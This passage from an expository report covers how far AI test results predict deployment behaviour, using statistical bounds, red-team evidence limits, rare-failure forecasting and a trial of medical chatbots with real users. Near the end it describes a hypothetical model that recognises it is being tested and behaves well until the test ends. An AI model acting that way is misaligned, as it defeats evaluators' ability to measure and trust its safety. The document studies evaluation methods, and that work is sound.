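Reweighting assumes that the same kind of case turns out the same way in both settings. Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim developed a theory of *transportability* to establish when that assumption is justified. According to *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026), researchers using the theory must state how the study setting differs from the target setting and which causal relationships stay the same. Those assumptions determine whether the effect in the target setting can be worked out from the existing evidence.

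In practice, researchers draw a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, and mark every variable that may work differently in the new setting. In the simplest favourable case, the settings differ only in the mix of some background characteristic z, such as whether customers have used a chatbot before. Then

P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) × P\*(z).

P refers to the study and P\* to the target setting. The outcome is y, and do(x) means that someone sets x, here the version of the assistant, rather than observing it. The outcome for each type of customer comes from the study, and only the mix of types comes from the target setting. The version must have the same effect on each type in both settings.

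Suppose the retailer runs a live trial of a new version on its website, where 80% of customers have used chatbots before. The new version raises the share of resolved cases by 4 points among these customers and lowers it by 2 points among newcomers to chatbots, for an average gain of 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 2 = 2.8 points. The retailer then buys a chain of shops where 70% of customers are newcomers to chatbots. The predicted effect there is 0.3 × 4 − 0.7 × 2 = −0.2 points, a slight fall in the share of resolved cases.

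Now suppose the chain's order database updates only overnight. The assistant will give out-of-date answers to both experienced and new customers, so the effects measured in the trial no longer hold for either group. Reweighting by experience can't fix this. A mark on the database in the diagram would show the retailer that it needs new evidence about that link, even if it can still use other parts of the trial.

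The formula also changes if the assistant influences z, for example if z is the length of its replies. The retailer then needs to weight by the reply lengths the new version would produce at the chain, rather than the lengths common there today.

In a 2018 study of pneumonia detection, which Mukundan and colleagues cite, the models' accuracy varied between hospitals, and there was evidence that they could use hospital-specific information. If a model can partly identify where an X-ray comes from and uses that as a clue to the diagnosis, its accuracy depends on a link between source and diagnosis that may not hold at another hospital. Adjusting for the patients' ages would not remove that dependence.

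This is also the main difficulty in applying transportability to language models. A retailer can probably list how its customers and databases differ between two settings, but listing the features of a conversation that affect the model's behaviour is much harder. A diagram that omits one of these features will produce a precise but wrong prediction.

### Bounds when some situations were never tested

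When a test omits part of real use, there is no failure rate for that part to reweight. The economist Charles Manski developed an approach for such cases called *partial identification*. The analyst reports every value consistent with the data and with the assumptions they are willing to defend, rather than adding assumptions until only one value remains.

Suppose the tests cover the kinds of questions that make up 90% of real use, and the assistant's failure rate on them is 0.1%. The retailer knows nothing about the other 10%. If u is the failure rate there, the overall rate is

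R = 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × u = 0.09% + 0.1 × u.

The unknown rate u must lie between 0% and 100%, so R lies between 0.09% and 10.09%. (These figures treat the 0.1% as exact, whereas a test of limited size adds uncertainty of its own.)

The range is 10 percentage points wide because the unknown share is 10%, and further tests on familiar questions cannot narrow it. If the assistant never failed on those, the range would still run from 0% to 10%. Testing new kinds of questions narrows the range by reducing the unknown share. If the retailer reduced that share to 2%, and the assistant also failed on 0.1% of the newly tested questions, the upper bound would fall to about 2.1%.

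The retailer might instead assume that the assistant fails at most ten times as often on unfamiliar questions as on familiar ones. Then u is at most 1%, and the upper bound falls to 0.09% + 0.1% = 0.19%. Other assumptions give other bounds:

| Assumed limit on the failure rate for unfamiliar questions | Upper bound on the overall rate |
|---|---|
| Same as for familiar questions (0.1%) | 0.10% |
| 10 times as high (1%) | 0.19% |
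| 100 times as high (10%) | 1.09% |
| No limit (100%) | 10.09% |

The test results are identical in every row, so the drop from 10.09% to 0.19% comes entirely from the assumption. A retailer who published only the 0.19% figure would be presenting a guess about untested questions as a measurement.

A tenfold limit may not be cautious enough. In the retailer's first test, the assistant misled customers on 12% of the questions that its documents did not answer and on none of the others. If the retailer had tested only questions that the documents answered, it would have measured a rate of zero, and the tenfold limit would also have been zero.

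One way to check such a limit is to leave out each familiar kind of question in turn and see how much more often the assistant fails on it than on the rest. In the delivery and refund example, the ratio was six. These ratios give some idea of how much failure rates differ between kinds of questions, although they cover only the kinds that somebody thought to test.

The retailer can also work backwards from its decision. Mukundan and colleagues argue that when evidence supports only a range, regulators should ask whether the proposed action would be justified throughout that range. Suppose the retailer is willing to release the assistant if it misleads customers in at most 0.5% of cases. The overall rate reaches 0.5% when u is 4.1%, or 41 times the familiar rate. The retailer then only needs to defend the claim that u is below 4.1%, rather than a precise figure. It could not defend that claim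 if many of the unfamiliar questions might be unanswerable, because the rate on unanswerable questions in its own records is 12%.

### Models with equal scores can behave differently

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) gave early and influential evidence that models with equal test scores can diverge under conditions the test did not cover. A training procedure is *underspecified* if it can produce many different models that do equally well on the test. The score then gives no reason to prefer the model that would behave better in the untested conditions. A developer might object that the bounds above are too pessimistic, because a model that does well on familiar questions has presumably learned something that also applies to unfamiliar ones, but this evidence is a reason to doubt that objection.

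In an example from Romero-Alvarado and colleagues, a system has to choose whichever of two pots contains more money. Suppose one system has no colour preference and another slightly prefers red. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue pot $200, both systems choose blue. If the red pot still holds $100 but the blue pot holds $101, the system that prefers red may choose wrongly. A test made up only of easy choices would give both systems full marks, however many choices it included. Mukundan and colleagues state the general principle that when two accounts agree on everything observable but disagree about the thing of interest, no procedure that uses only those observations is guaranteed to pick the right one.

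The 2020 paper predates today's general-purpose chatbots. Later evidence on language models supports the same conclusion, though it tests the idea less directly. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) examined how well language models estimate probabilities for a task without seeing examples of it. A single dataset can supply many such tasks, such as predicting people's income or voting habits from their other survey answers. Performance varied greatly between tasks on the same dataset, and success on fields that researchers could check often did not carry over to a particular field they could not check. Models' ratings of their own skill, based on a description of the task, were comparatively unreliable predictors of performance.

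That study compares tasks, so the experiments on tendencies by Romero-Alvarado and colleagues are a closer parallel to D'Amour and colleagues' comparison of models. Among systems with similar capabilities, differences in tendencies such as risk aversion led to predictable differences in performance. Those tendencies came from prompts, so the result doesn't show how often ordinary training produces models that differ in this way.

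A developer can use underspecification to look for gaps in a test by giving unusual questions to several candidate models that scored equally on it. If their answers differ, the test did not determine something important about their behaviour. Agreement is weaker evidence, since models with similar training may share a fault.

### Predicting success from the demands of a task

Unfamiliar questions usually have something in common with familiar ones, which the bounds in the 90/10 example ignore. A question about a product recall may be new to the assistant, but answering it takes reading, arithmetic and knowledge of the rules, as many old questions did. If the retailer knew how these demands affect the assistant's success, it could predict how well the assistant would do on the new question.

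*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* sets out a general framework for such predictions. A second model, the predictor, estimates the chance that the original system will succeed in a given situation. The unpredictability of a system is the smallest average error that any predictor within a chosen budget can achieve:

Q = min E[ S(p̂(V | situation), V) ].

Here V is the outcome, p̂ is the predictor's estimate of its probability, and S is a penalty that is lowest, on average, when the estimate matches the true probability. Some error may be unavoidable. If a system's success is truly random with probability 0.7, the best estimate is 0.7, and the average penalty under squared error is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. A system that always fails has an unpredictability of zero, so a developer has to weigh predictability against performance.

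The practical aim is to find the system's *validity envelope*, the conditions under which one can predict that it will work. Formally, this is the largest part of the distribution of situations in which expected performance is at least ω and prediction error is at most σ. Whoever sets the standard chooses both thresholds. Outside the envelope, the system declines the task or passes it to someone else.

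The retailer can use this to shrink the unknown part of real use. Suppose a filter sends 95% of unfamiliar questions to human staff. The unfamiliar questions that the assistant still answers then make up only 0.5% of all traffic, and the upper bound on its misleading replies falls from 10.09% to 0.59% of all questions, with no assumption about how often it fails on unfamiliar ones. However, the retailer now has to rely on the filter, which it can test only on unfamiliar questions that it has managed to collect or invent.

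In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) built predictors of this kind and tested them on material outside their training data. They began with written scales for 18 kinds of demand, including logical reasoning, attention and knowledge of the natural sciences. Each scale runs from 0, for a question that makes no such demand, to 5 and above. The language model GPT-4o then used the scales to rate 16,108 questions from 20 existing benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). On a sample, its ratings agreed well with the consensus of five people, averaging 0.86 on an index where 1 is perfect agreement.

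Fifteen language models answered the questions. For each model and each kind of demand, the researchers plotted success against the level of demand and defined the model's ability as the level at which it succeeds half the time. In their example, a system with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales faces a question with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The system would be expected to fail because its second ability, 2, is below the demand of 4.

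In a version of the paper published under the same title in *Nature*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) apply this to a small reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Its abilities in quantitative, logical and inductive reasoning are 4.5, 4.3 and 4.2. A typical question from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, requires only 2, 1 and 0, and the model answered 90.5% of that set correctly. It answered 13.3% correctly on a set of hard olympiad problems with demands around 4 and 5. It scored slightly lower on GPQA, the graduate science questions, than on an easier olympiad set (59.1% compared with 61.8%). GPQA requires less reasoning but more specialist knowledge. All of these sets supposedly measure reasoning, but a developer who knew the model's score on only one of them would have predicted its scores on the others badly.

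To make the forecasts, the researchers trained a separate predictor for each language model. Each predictor estimates the chance of success from the 18 ratings and a rating of how hard the answer is to guess. The researchers compared these predictors with a language model trained to predict success from the question's text, and with a simpler predictor based on numerical representations of the words. The table gives the AUROC, which is the probability that a predictor assigns a higher chance of success to a question the model gets right than to one it gets wrong. Random guessing would score 0.5. The averages give more weight to the more accurate models.

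| Material withheld from the predictor | Rated demands | Trained language model | Word representations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions from familiar tasks | 0.839 | 0.840 | 0.805 |
| Whole tasks | 0.810 | 0.788 | 0.740 |
| Whole benchmarks | 0.747 | 0.692 | 0.480 |

The two best predictors performed almost equally well on familiar tasks, but one was clearly better on new benchmarks. This is an example of underspecification, because a developer could not have told from the familiar tasks which predictor to trust elsewhere. Human-readable demands seem to carry over better than patterns in wording, but they also lose a good part of their predictive power.

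The loss varied between models. For GPT-4o, the AUROC of the demand-based predictor fell from 0.882 on familiar tasks to 0.826 on new benchmarks. For o1, a reasoning model and the most accurate of the fifteen, it fell from 0.853 to 0.710. Zhou and colleagues offer two explanations. Their benchmarks cover only some combinations of demands, and they contain too few very hard questions to find the limits of the strongest models. Zhou and colleagues expect better coverage to make predictions for new benchmarks as good as those for familiar tasks, but they haven't shown this. Much stronger models have appeared since, so the shortage of hard questions is probably a bigger problem now.

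Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the work for general readers, claims an accuracy of about 88% on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o. The claim seems to come from the 0.882 above, which is an AUROC for familiar tasks, not a percentage of correct predictions. The lower figures are more relevant to unfamiliar deployments.

For a company that wants to predict a rate, *calibration* matters more than AUROC. A predictor is well calibrated if, for example, the model succeeds on about 70% of the questions to which the predictor gives a 70% chance. The average gap between predicted and actual success rates was 1.1 percentage points on familiar tasks and 3.7 on new benchmarks. Errors of this size are small enough to forecast whether a model will answer roughly 70% or 80% of a new set of questions correctly, but too large to predict the retailer's rate of misleading replies, which was 1.2%.

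The method also leaves out much of what deployment involves. Zhou and colleagues studied only language models working with text, on questions that a grader could mark, and they note that the scales do not fully cover abilities such as navigation. The 2025 version adds that few of the benchmarks require a system to interact with its surroundings or adapt its decisions. The scales also do not cover tendencies. One scale rates how far a question requires a system to distinguish what it knows from what it doesn't. That ability is relevant to invented refund rules, but the scale does not measure whether a system habitually uses it. The researchers suggest that others add scales for tendencies, which Romero-Alvarado and colleagues have begun to do.

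The main advantage when the deployment is uncertain is that the retailer doesn't have to foresee every question. It can rate how demanding each one is as it arrives and send those that seem too demanding to staff. But to forecast next year's failure rate before release, it would still need to know how often each kind of question will come up.

### Specifying the context before testing

All of these methods need someone to describe the deployment: which groups to weight, which mechanisms may differ, and how much of real use the test covers. In March 2026, Holmes and colleagues proposed that organisations do this systematically before they choose any test. A team uses interviews, workshops and internal documents to find out what matters to the people who will use the system or be affected by it. The team turns vague worries into observable properties. For example, a manager's question about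 whether staff are losing skills becomes a measure of over-reliance. The team records the results in a *context brief*.

The brief for the team's hypothetical rail operator lists what nobody knows yet about the ranking software, such as how often recruiters override it, in which direction, and whether anyone records the overrides. The team then separates the questions that tests on a computer can settle from those that require observing the workplace, much as Raman and colleagues do with assumptions.

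A brief of this kind would help the retailer notice gaps. For example, it might show that the assistant's test has no questions from customers who are angry or in a hurry, but it would not show how common such customers will be. Holmes and colleagues acknowledge that an invented case cannot replace experience with real deployments, and that the process relies on internal documents, which are often incomplete or out of date. There is no evidence yet that organisations with a context brief make better forecasts.

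Mukundan and colleagues raise an objection that applies to any numerical prediction made from a description of the context. One can always write down a probability distribution over the conversations a system might have, but that does not show that future conversations will follow it. What a user types next may depend on the user's choices, the model's last reply, the design of the interface and the workflow around it. A record of past conversations is not enough to identify the process that will produce the next ones.

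Suppose a retailer's old assistant gave short answers, so customers often asked a follow-up question. The new version gives long answers, after which some customers leave and others ask about a detail they would not otherwise have noticed. The customers and products are the same, but the conversations differ because the assistant does. Logs from the old version are therefore not a random sample of the conversations the new version will have, however many logs the retailer has.

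The objection also affects the bounds, because they assume that the tests cover 90% of real use, which is itself a prediction about future traffic. If unfamiliar questions turn out to make up 20% of use, the upper bound rises from 10.09% to 20.08%, or from 0.19% to 0.28% with the tenfold limit.

This criticism mostly does not apply to the proposal by Holmes and colleagues, because a context brief lists properties to measure and uncertainties to resolve without specifying a distribution. It would apply to a developer who used a brief to justify a specific failure rate. That developer would need separate evidence that the situations in the brief will occur about as often as the developer assumed when calculating the rate.

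Mukundan and colleagues accept numerical predictions in some cases. They think a distribution may be defensible for a bounded workflow, and that tests over a range of plausible scenarios can support narrower claims elsewhere. They want regulators to require each claim to state the tasks, populations, languages, interfaces, tools and model versions it covers, with evidence connecting the tests to those limits. This seems the right way to combine the two positions. If customers can track an order only by filling in a fixed form, the retailer can control most of what the assistant receives, and a recent sample could justify a single predicted rate. If customers can raise anything in open conversation, the retailer should publish a range, along with the share of unfamiliar questions and the maximum failure rate on them that it assumed.

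## What a clean test result shows about rare failures

Suppose the retailer tests its assistant on 1,000 recent requests from a fixed order-tracking form and finds no misleading replies. The true failure rate may still be above zero, because a sample of that size can easily miss a rare failure.

### The rule of three

If each reply misleads the customer with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of n clean replies is (1 − p)^n. By convention, statisticians reject values of p that would produce a clean run less than 5% of the time. The largest value they cannot reject satisfies

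(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

This is the *rule of three*, which James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand set out in a medical journal in 1983. The retailer's upper bound is 3/1,000, or 0.3%. That is the highest failure rate its test cannot rule out, and the likely rate may be much lower.

The bound covers only failures that the scoring would catch. If the retailer's marking model misses half of all misleading replies, the bound doubles to 0.6%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, which recommends the rule for medical studies with more than 30 participants, also advises reviewers to ask how thoroughly investigators looked for harm.

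### Tests are much smaller than deployments

A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has a 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁷)^1,000,000, or about 10%, chance of appearing at least once in a test of a million. In 100 million real conversations, it should occur about ten times. The developer would have to test 30 million conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing it even once. Replaying past conversations to simulate deployment has the same limit.

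Estimating how often a failure occurs takes more data than detecting it once, because a single occurrence leaves the rate very uncertain. According to *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026), a reliable estimate of a rate near 1 in 100,000 may take about a million samples.

### How far a clean run should change a belief

The rule of three gives a bound, but a developer may also want to know how much a clean run should change its opinion of the model. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates this for *red-teaming*, in which testers try to provoke harmful output. The paper is a July preprint from the research arm of APIsec, a security company. Its mathematics is elementary, as Kaur acknowledges, so readers can check it.

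Kaur compares a riskier hypothesis, under which the harm rate is p, with a safer one, under which it is rp. The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the test result under the riskier hypothesis divided by its probability under the safer one. For a clean run of n prompts it is

Λ₀ = [(1 − p)/(1 − rp)]^n.

Multiplying the earlier odds on the riskier hypothesis by this ratio gives the new odds. For example, with 520 prompts (the size of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests) and harm rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, the ratio is 0.77. Someone who thought the two hypotheses equally likely should then lower the probability of the riskier one from 50% to 44%.

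The *evidential ceiling* is the largest factor by which one result can move the odds within a given testing budget. With a fixed set of prompts, a clean run is the strongest possible evidence for safety, so it sets the ceiling in that direction. To multiply the odds by τ or less, a clean run needs about

n = ln(1/τ) / (p(1 − r))

prompts. If the developer can afford at most N prompts, the lowest harm rate at which this is possible is

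p_min = ln(1/τ) / (N(1 − r)).

With N = 100,000, r = 0.5 and a target of halving the odds, p_min is about 1.4 in 100,000. Below that rate, a clean run of up to 100,000 prompts cannot halve the odds, however varied the prompts are. The table gives the number of prompts required when r = 0.5.

| Effect of a clean run on the odds | Harm rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halves them | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
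| Divides them by 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Divides them by 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

Kaur bases the target for testing on how bad each error would be. If releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the model is initially as likely to be safe as unsafe, the developer should release it only after test results have lowered the odds that it is unsafe by a factor of 100.

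The limit of 100,000 prompts is an assumption about cost, and some researchers have collected far more data on small models. But if testing for a harm requires expert graders or long tasks, even 100,000 trials may be unrealistic.

### When one failure counts for more than a clean run

If exactly one of the n prompts produces harm, the likelihood ratio is

Λ₁ = (1/r) × [(1 − p)/(1 − rp)]^(n−1).

With 520 prompts and r = 0.5, the two results change the odds on the riskier hypothesis as follows.

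| Harm rate under the riskier hypothesis | A clean run multiplies the odds by | One failure multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| 0.5% | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| 0.1% | 0.77 | 1.54 |
| 0.01% | 0.97 | 1.95 |
| 0.001% | 0.997 | 1.99 |

When a harm is rare, a clean run barely changes the odds, but one failure almost doubles them. The two results move the odds equally, in opposite directions, at a harm rate of about ln(1/r) / (2n(1 − r)), which here is 0.133%. Above that rate, a clean run moves the odds more than one failure does.

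Kaur says that the clean run outweighs a single failure above the crossing point, which is easy to misread as meaning that the two results always support opposite hypotheses there. At a harm rate of 1%, the riskier hypothesis predicts about five failures in 520 prompts and the safer one between two and three, so a single failure also favours the safer hypothesis. The two results support opposite hypotheses, with the clean run weighing more, only at harm rates between about 0.13% and 0.27%.

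The crossing point also depends on r. If the safer model fails a hundredth as often as the riskier one, rather than half as often, a single failure can multiply the odds by almost 100, and the crossing point rises to about 0.45%. A single failure matters even more when testers want to know whether the model can produce a certain output at all, because a failure they can reproduce nearly settles the question and a clean run hardly affects it.

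### An audit of eight test suites

Kaur then applied these standards to eight safety test suites. Kaur took only the number of prompts from each suite and assumed the same harm rates for all of them.

A model with a harm rate of 1% has less than a 5% chance of passing 299 prompts without a failure, and seven of the eight suites have at least that many prompts. At a harm rate of 0.1%, it takes 2,995 prompts to bring that chance below 5%, but the largest suite has only 2,100. A model with a 0.1% harm rate would have a 59% chance of passing all of AdvBench.

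Comparing two models is harder. If the true harm rate falls from 1% to 0.5%, AdvBench has a 23% chance of detecting the improvement, and the largest suite, SafetyBench, has a 59% chance. Reaching an 80% chance would take about 3,700 prompts for each model.

These figures are sample sizes, not rankings of the suites' quality. SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions, and the 250 prompts that Kaur counts from another suite, XSTest, measure whether a model refuses harmless requests.

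Kaur also compared the prompts in AdvBench and a similar suite, HarmBench, with 9,089 real user questions. The test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real questions. That comparison covers only ordinary use, and the test prompts may be much closer to what attackers write.

### Telling safe models from unsafe ones

The harm rate in a test depends on the testers' methods as well as on the model. Let q₁ be the chance that a testing procedure elicits harm from an unsafe model, and q₀ the chance that it elicits harm from an acceptably safe one. If n independent runs elicit nothing, the likelihood ratio is

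[(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)]^n.

Red-teamers often report the *attack success rate*, the share of attempts that produce harm. Kaur uses invented figures to show why this is a poor measure of a test. Suppose a campaign by expert attackers works on 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. The campaign then fails against 10% of unsafe models and 90% of safe ones, so a failure against a new model divides the odds that it is unsafe by nine. At a harm rate of 0.1%, a clean run on fixed prompts would need about 4,400 prompts to lower the odds as much.

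Now suppose the campaign still works on 90% of unsafe models but also works on 85% of safe ones. Even five independent failed campaigns would then divide the odds that the model is unsafe by only 7.6. If the campaign worked equally often on both, its failure would provide no evidence.

Testers can estimate q₁ by running the procedure on a model they know has the dangerous ability. Estimating q₀ is harder, because it requires a model they already know is safe enough. They must also count a whole campaign as one trial, even if it includes a hundred prompts, because an attacker chooses each prompt after seeing the reply to the previous one.

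### Forecasting failures from near misses

Language models vary their replies, so a test without failures may still include prompts that the model usually refuses but occasionally answers harmfully. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta. When the model chose its likeliest next word at every step, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When they sampled 10,000 replies to each request, 74% of the requests drew at least one harmful reply.

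Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used such near misses to forecast failures among far more prompts than they tested. Most of the team worked at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. Their method has four steps:

1. Estimate each test prompt's *elicitation probability* p, the chance that a reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour.
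2. Convert p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which spreads out very small probabilities.
3. Fit a straight line, ln S(ψ) = aψ + b, to the ten highest scores. S(ψ) is the share of prompts that score above ψ, and the slope a is negative.
4. Extend the line to S = 1/n, which gives a forecast of the highest score among n prompts: ψ = −(ln n + b)/a.

Extreme value theory, the mathematics of the largest values in big samples, predicts this straight line for many distributions but not all. Suppose the slope is −3 and the worst of 100 test prompts has a 1 in 10 billion chance of eliciting the behaviour. With a thousand times as many prompts, the highest score rises by ln(1,000)/3 ≈ 2.3, which divides −ln p by ten. The worst of 100,000 prompts should then have about a 1 in 10 chance of eliciting the behaviour.

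Jones and colleagues tested the method on 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances, generating 100,000 prompts for each. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They mostly measured the probability that the model would produce one specific sentence or keyword, which takes little compute but only approximates the probability of a useful harmful answer.

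Across four Claude models, the new forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was typically off by a factor of about 250. The new forecasts were within a factor of ten in 72% of cases. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

The method did better at forecasting the share of prompts with an elicitation probability above a chosen threshold. Its typical error was a factor of six or seven, compared with more than 2,000 for the simpler method. In a smaller experiment that used complete replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the typical error in the highest probability was a factor of 1.5. A 50-fold error might be tolerable when a developer is comparing risks that differ by many orders of magnitude, but with an error that large the developer could not tell whether to expect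 two failures or 100.

Small chances of harm also add up over many prompts. If each of 100,000 prompts has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing harm, the chance that at least one does is 63%. Jones and colleagues forecast this combined risk with a typical error of about 20.

In all of these experiments, the test and deployment prompts came from the same source, and the simulated deployments were at most a thousand times larger than the tests. The researchers acknowledge that the forecast is sensitive to which ten prompts score highest and that real attackers may adapt to the model.

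### A later test on real prompts

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the forecast on prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. They measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest probability was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, which they chose for its large error, they used 250 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 2,050 others, and the forecast was about 60 times too low.

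One possible cause is that the line curves. The forecast is too low if high scores become rare more slowly than a straight line implies, and too high if the scores approach a maximum. On other measures computed from WildChat, Schwarzer and Niekum found average errors in both directions.

The test may also lack a rare but dangerous kind of prompt. In one artificial experiment, specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of prompts. At that rate, a test set of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of containing none, while a deployment set of 891 has a 94% chance of containing at least one. If the test set contains none, the line fitted to its results describes only the milder prompts.

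The risk is greater if test and deployment prompts come from different distributions. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions can be almost identical by common statistical measures and still differ by any amount in their worst cases. For example, changing two prompts in a million barely affects the overall comparison, but those two may cause a disaster. A developer therefore cannot justify a forecast of rare failures by showing that its test prompts resemble real traffic on average.

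They propose training the model so that its worst failures follow the line. This reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 when a small model had to guard a password, and a gentler version reduced it by a factor of 3.2 on the toxic prompts. They trained models of up to 8 billion parameters and tested only kinds of prompts covered in training.

More efficient sampling can improve the elicitation probabilities that go into a forecast. Angell and colleagues sample replies from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and weight each harmful reply by

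P(reply | original model) / P(reply | unsafe version).

If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely as the original model to produce a certain reply, each occurrence counts as one thousandth of an occurrence. With 500 samples, the method can estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. The researchers report that they accurately predicted average and worst-case harm on new requests by applying extreme value theory to these estimates. But they also found that innocent rewording could change a request's probability of harm by several orders of magnitude.

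*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) found that QLD, another extrapolation method, overestimated probabilities, especially for the rarest events.

### Related prompts count for less

The rule of three and Kaur's likelihood ratios assume independent trials. But test designers often write many prompts from one template, and a model that handles one of them will probably handle the rest. If the average family has m prompts and results within a family have correlation ρ, the *effective sample size* is

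n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

For 520 prompts in families of 25 with a correlation of 0.1, the effective sample size is 520/3.4 ≈ 153. Using 153 in the rule of three raises the upper bound on the failure rate from about 0.6% to 2%. Kaur warns that this substitution is approximate and recommends modelling the correlation directly.

Real tests can be much more repetitive. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of advice on industrial maintenance, has about 45 questions for each underlying rule, with correlations near 0.9. Its effective sample size is only about 130, and correcting for this widens the margin of error from 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points. In *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2025) grouped prompts by meaning in four sets of attacks on two small models. They estimate that the usual analysis overstates the number of independent prompts by a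 factor of 1.3 to 5.6. With a factor of 5.6, the retailer's bound from 1,000 clean replies would rise from 0.3% to about 1.7%.

Repeating the same item adds even less information, because the effective sample size approaches but never exceeds 1/ρ as the number of repeats grows. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten ratings of the same item by a language model were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings. The retailer would therefore learn little by having its marking model score each reply ten times.

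Developers don't always publish enough information to make these corrections. Kaur cites Anthropic's 2023 report on Claude 2, in which 4 of 328 prompts produced a reply worse than a standard refusal. Anthropic sampled five replies per prompt, or 1,640 in all, but did not report how many were harmful. Readers can estimate the share of prompts that led to a harmful reply, but not the share of replies that were harmful, which matters more to users.

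### One decision behind every reply

Even varied prompts are not independent tests if one decision by the model governs all its replies. A model that recognises it is being tested might decide at the start to behave well until the test ends. Kaur points out that the replies together then provide no more evidence about the model's safety than that single decision does.

Suppose an unsafe model has an 80% chance of recognising the test at the start and behaving well throughout. It then has at least an 80% chance of producing a clean run, so the likelihood ratio cannot fall below 0.8. Someone who began with even odds should still put the probability that the model is unsafe at 44% or more, whether the clean run lasted a thousand prompts or a hundred million. To learn more, the developer would have to make the test harder to recognise or find another kind of evidence.

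## Trials that compare test scores with results in people's hands

The calculations for rare failures treat each reply as a success or a failure in itself. In use, the outcome often depends on what the person using the model does. A patient may misread sound advice, or never mention the symptom that would have changed it. Several research teams have therefore measured both models' test scores and a result closer to the target outcome.

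### Medical advice that users did not take away

Bean, Payne and colleagues, in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested whether chatbots help people decide what to do about a health problem. Their trial appeared in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026, but they collected the data between August and October 2024, using GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. They agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. The researchers then randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the UK to one of the three models or to a control group, whose members could use whatever they would normally use at home. They collected 600 responses from each group.

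The researchers also gave each model the full text of every scenario. On average, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course in less than 44.2%. They were no better than the control group at choosing a course of action, and the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13).

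The transcripts show where the correct answers went missing.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | Named one while talking to a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

Accuracy fell by about 26 percentage points from the full scenario to the conversation, and by at least another 34 from the conversation to the participant's final answer. Command R+ did worst of the three models on the full scenarios and best in conversation, but the margins of error in conversation overlap, so the reversal may be due to chance.

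Part of the first loss came from what people typed. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's opening message left out important information. Users supplied it later in only seven of those 16. The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, and one was correctly told to seek emergency care while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

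The second loss came when participants chose among the models' suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions participants finally listed, 38.7% were correct, so their choices were only slightly more accurate than the models' suggestions as a whole.

The retailer with the support assistant would need different measurements to detect the two losses. Scoring replies to complete, well-written questions would miss both. Scoring transcripts of real conversations would reveal the first, but to detect the second, the retailer would have to ask customers what they concluded or watch what they did.

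### Benchmarks and simulated patients as predictors

Bean and colleagues tried two ways to find such a gap without recruiting 1,298 people. One used 236 questions about the conditions in their scenarios, taken from MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams. The models mostly reached the pass mark of about 60%. Yet in several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions for a scenario while fewer than 20% of its users handled that scenario correctly. Across scenarios, the exam scores were largely uncorrelated with users' results.

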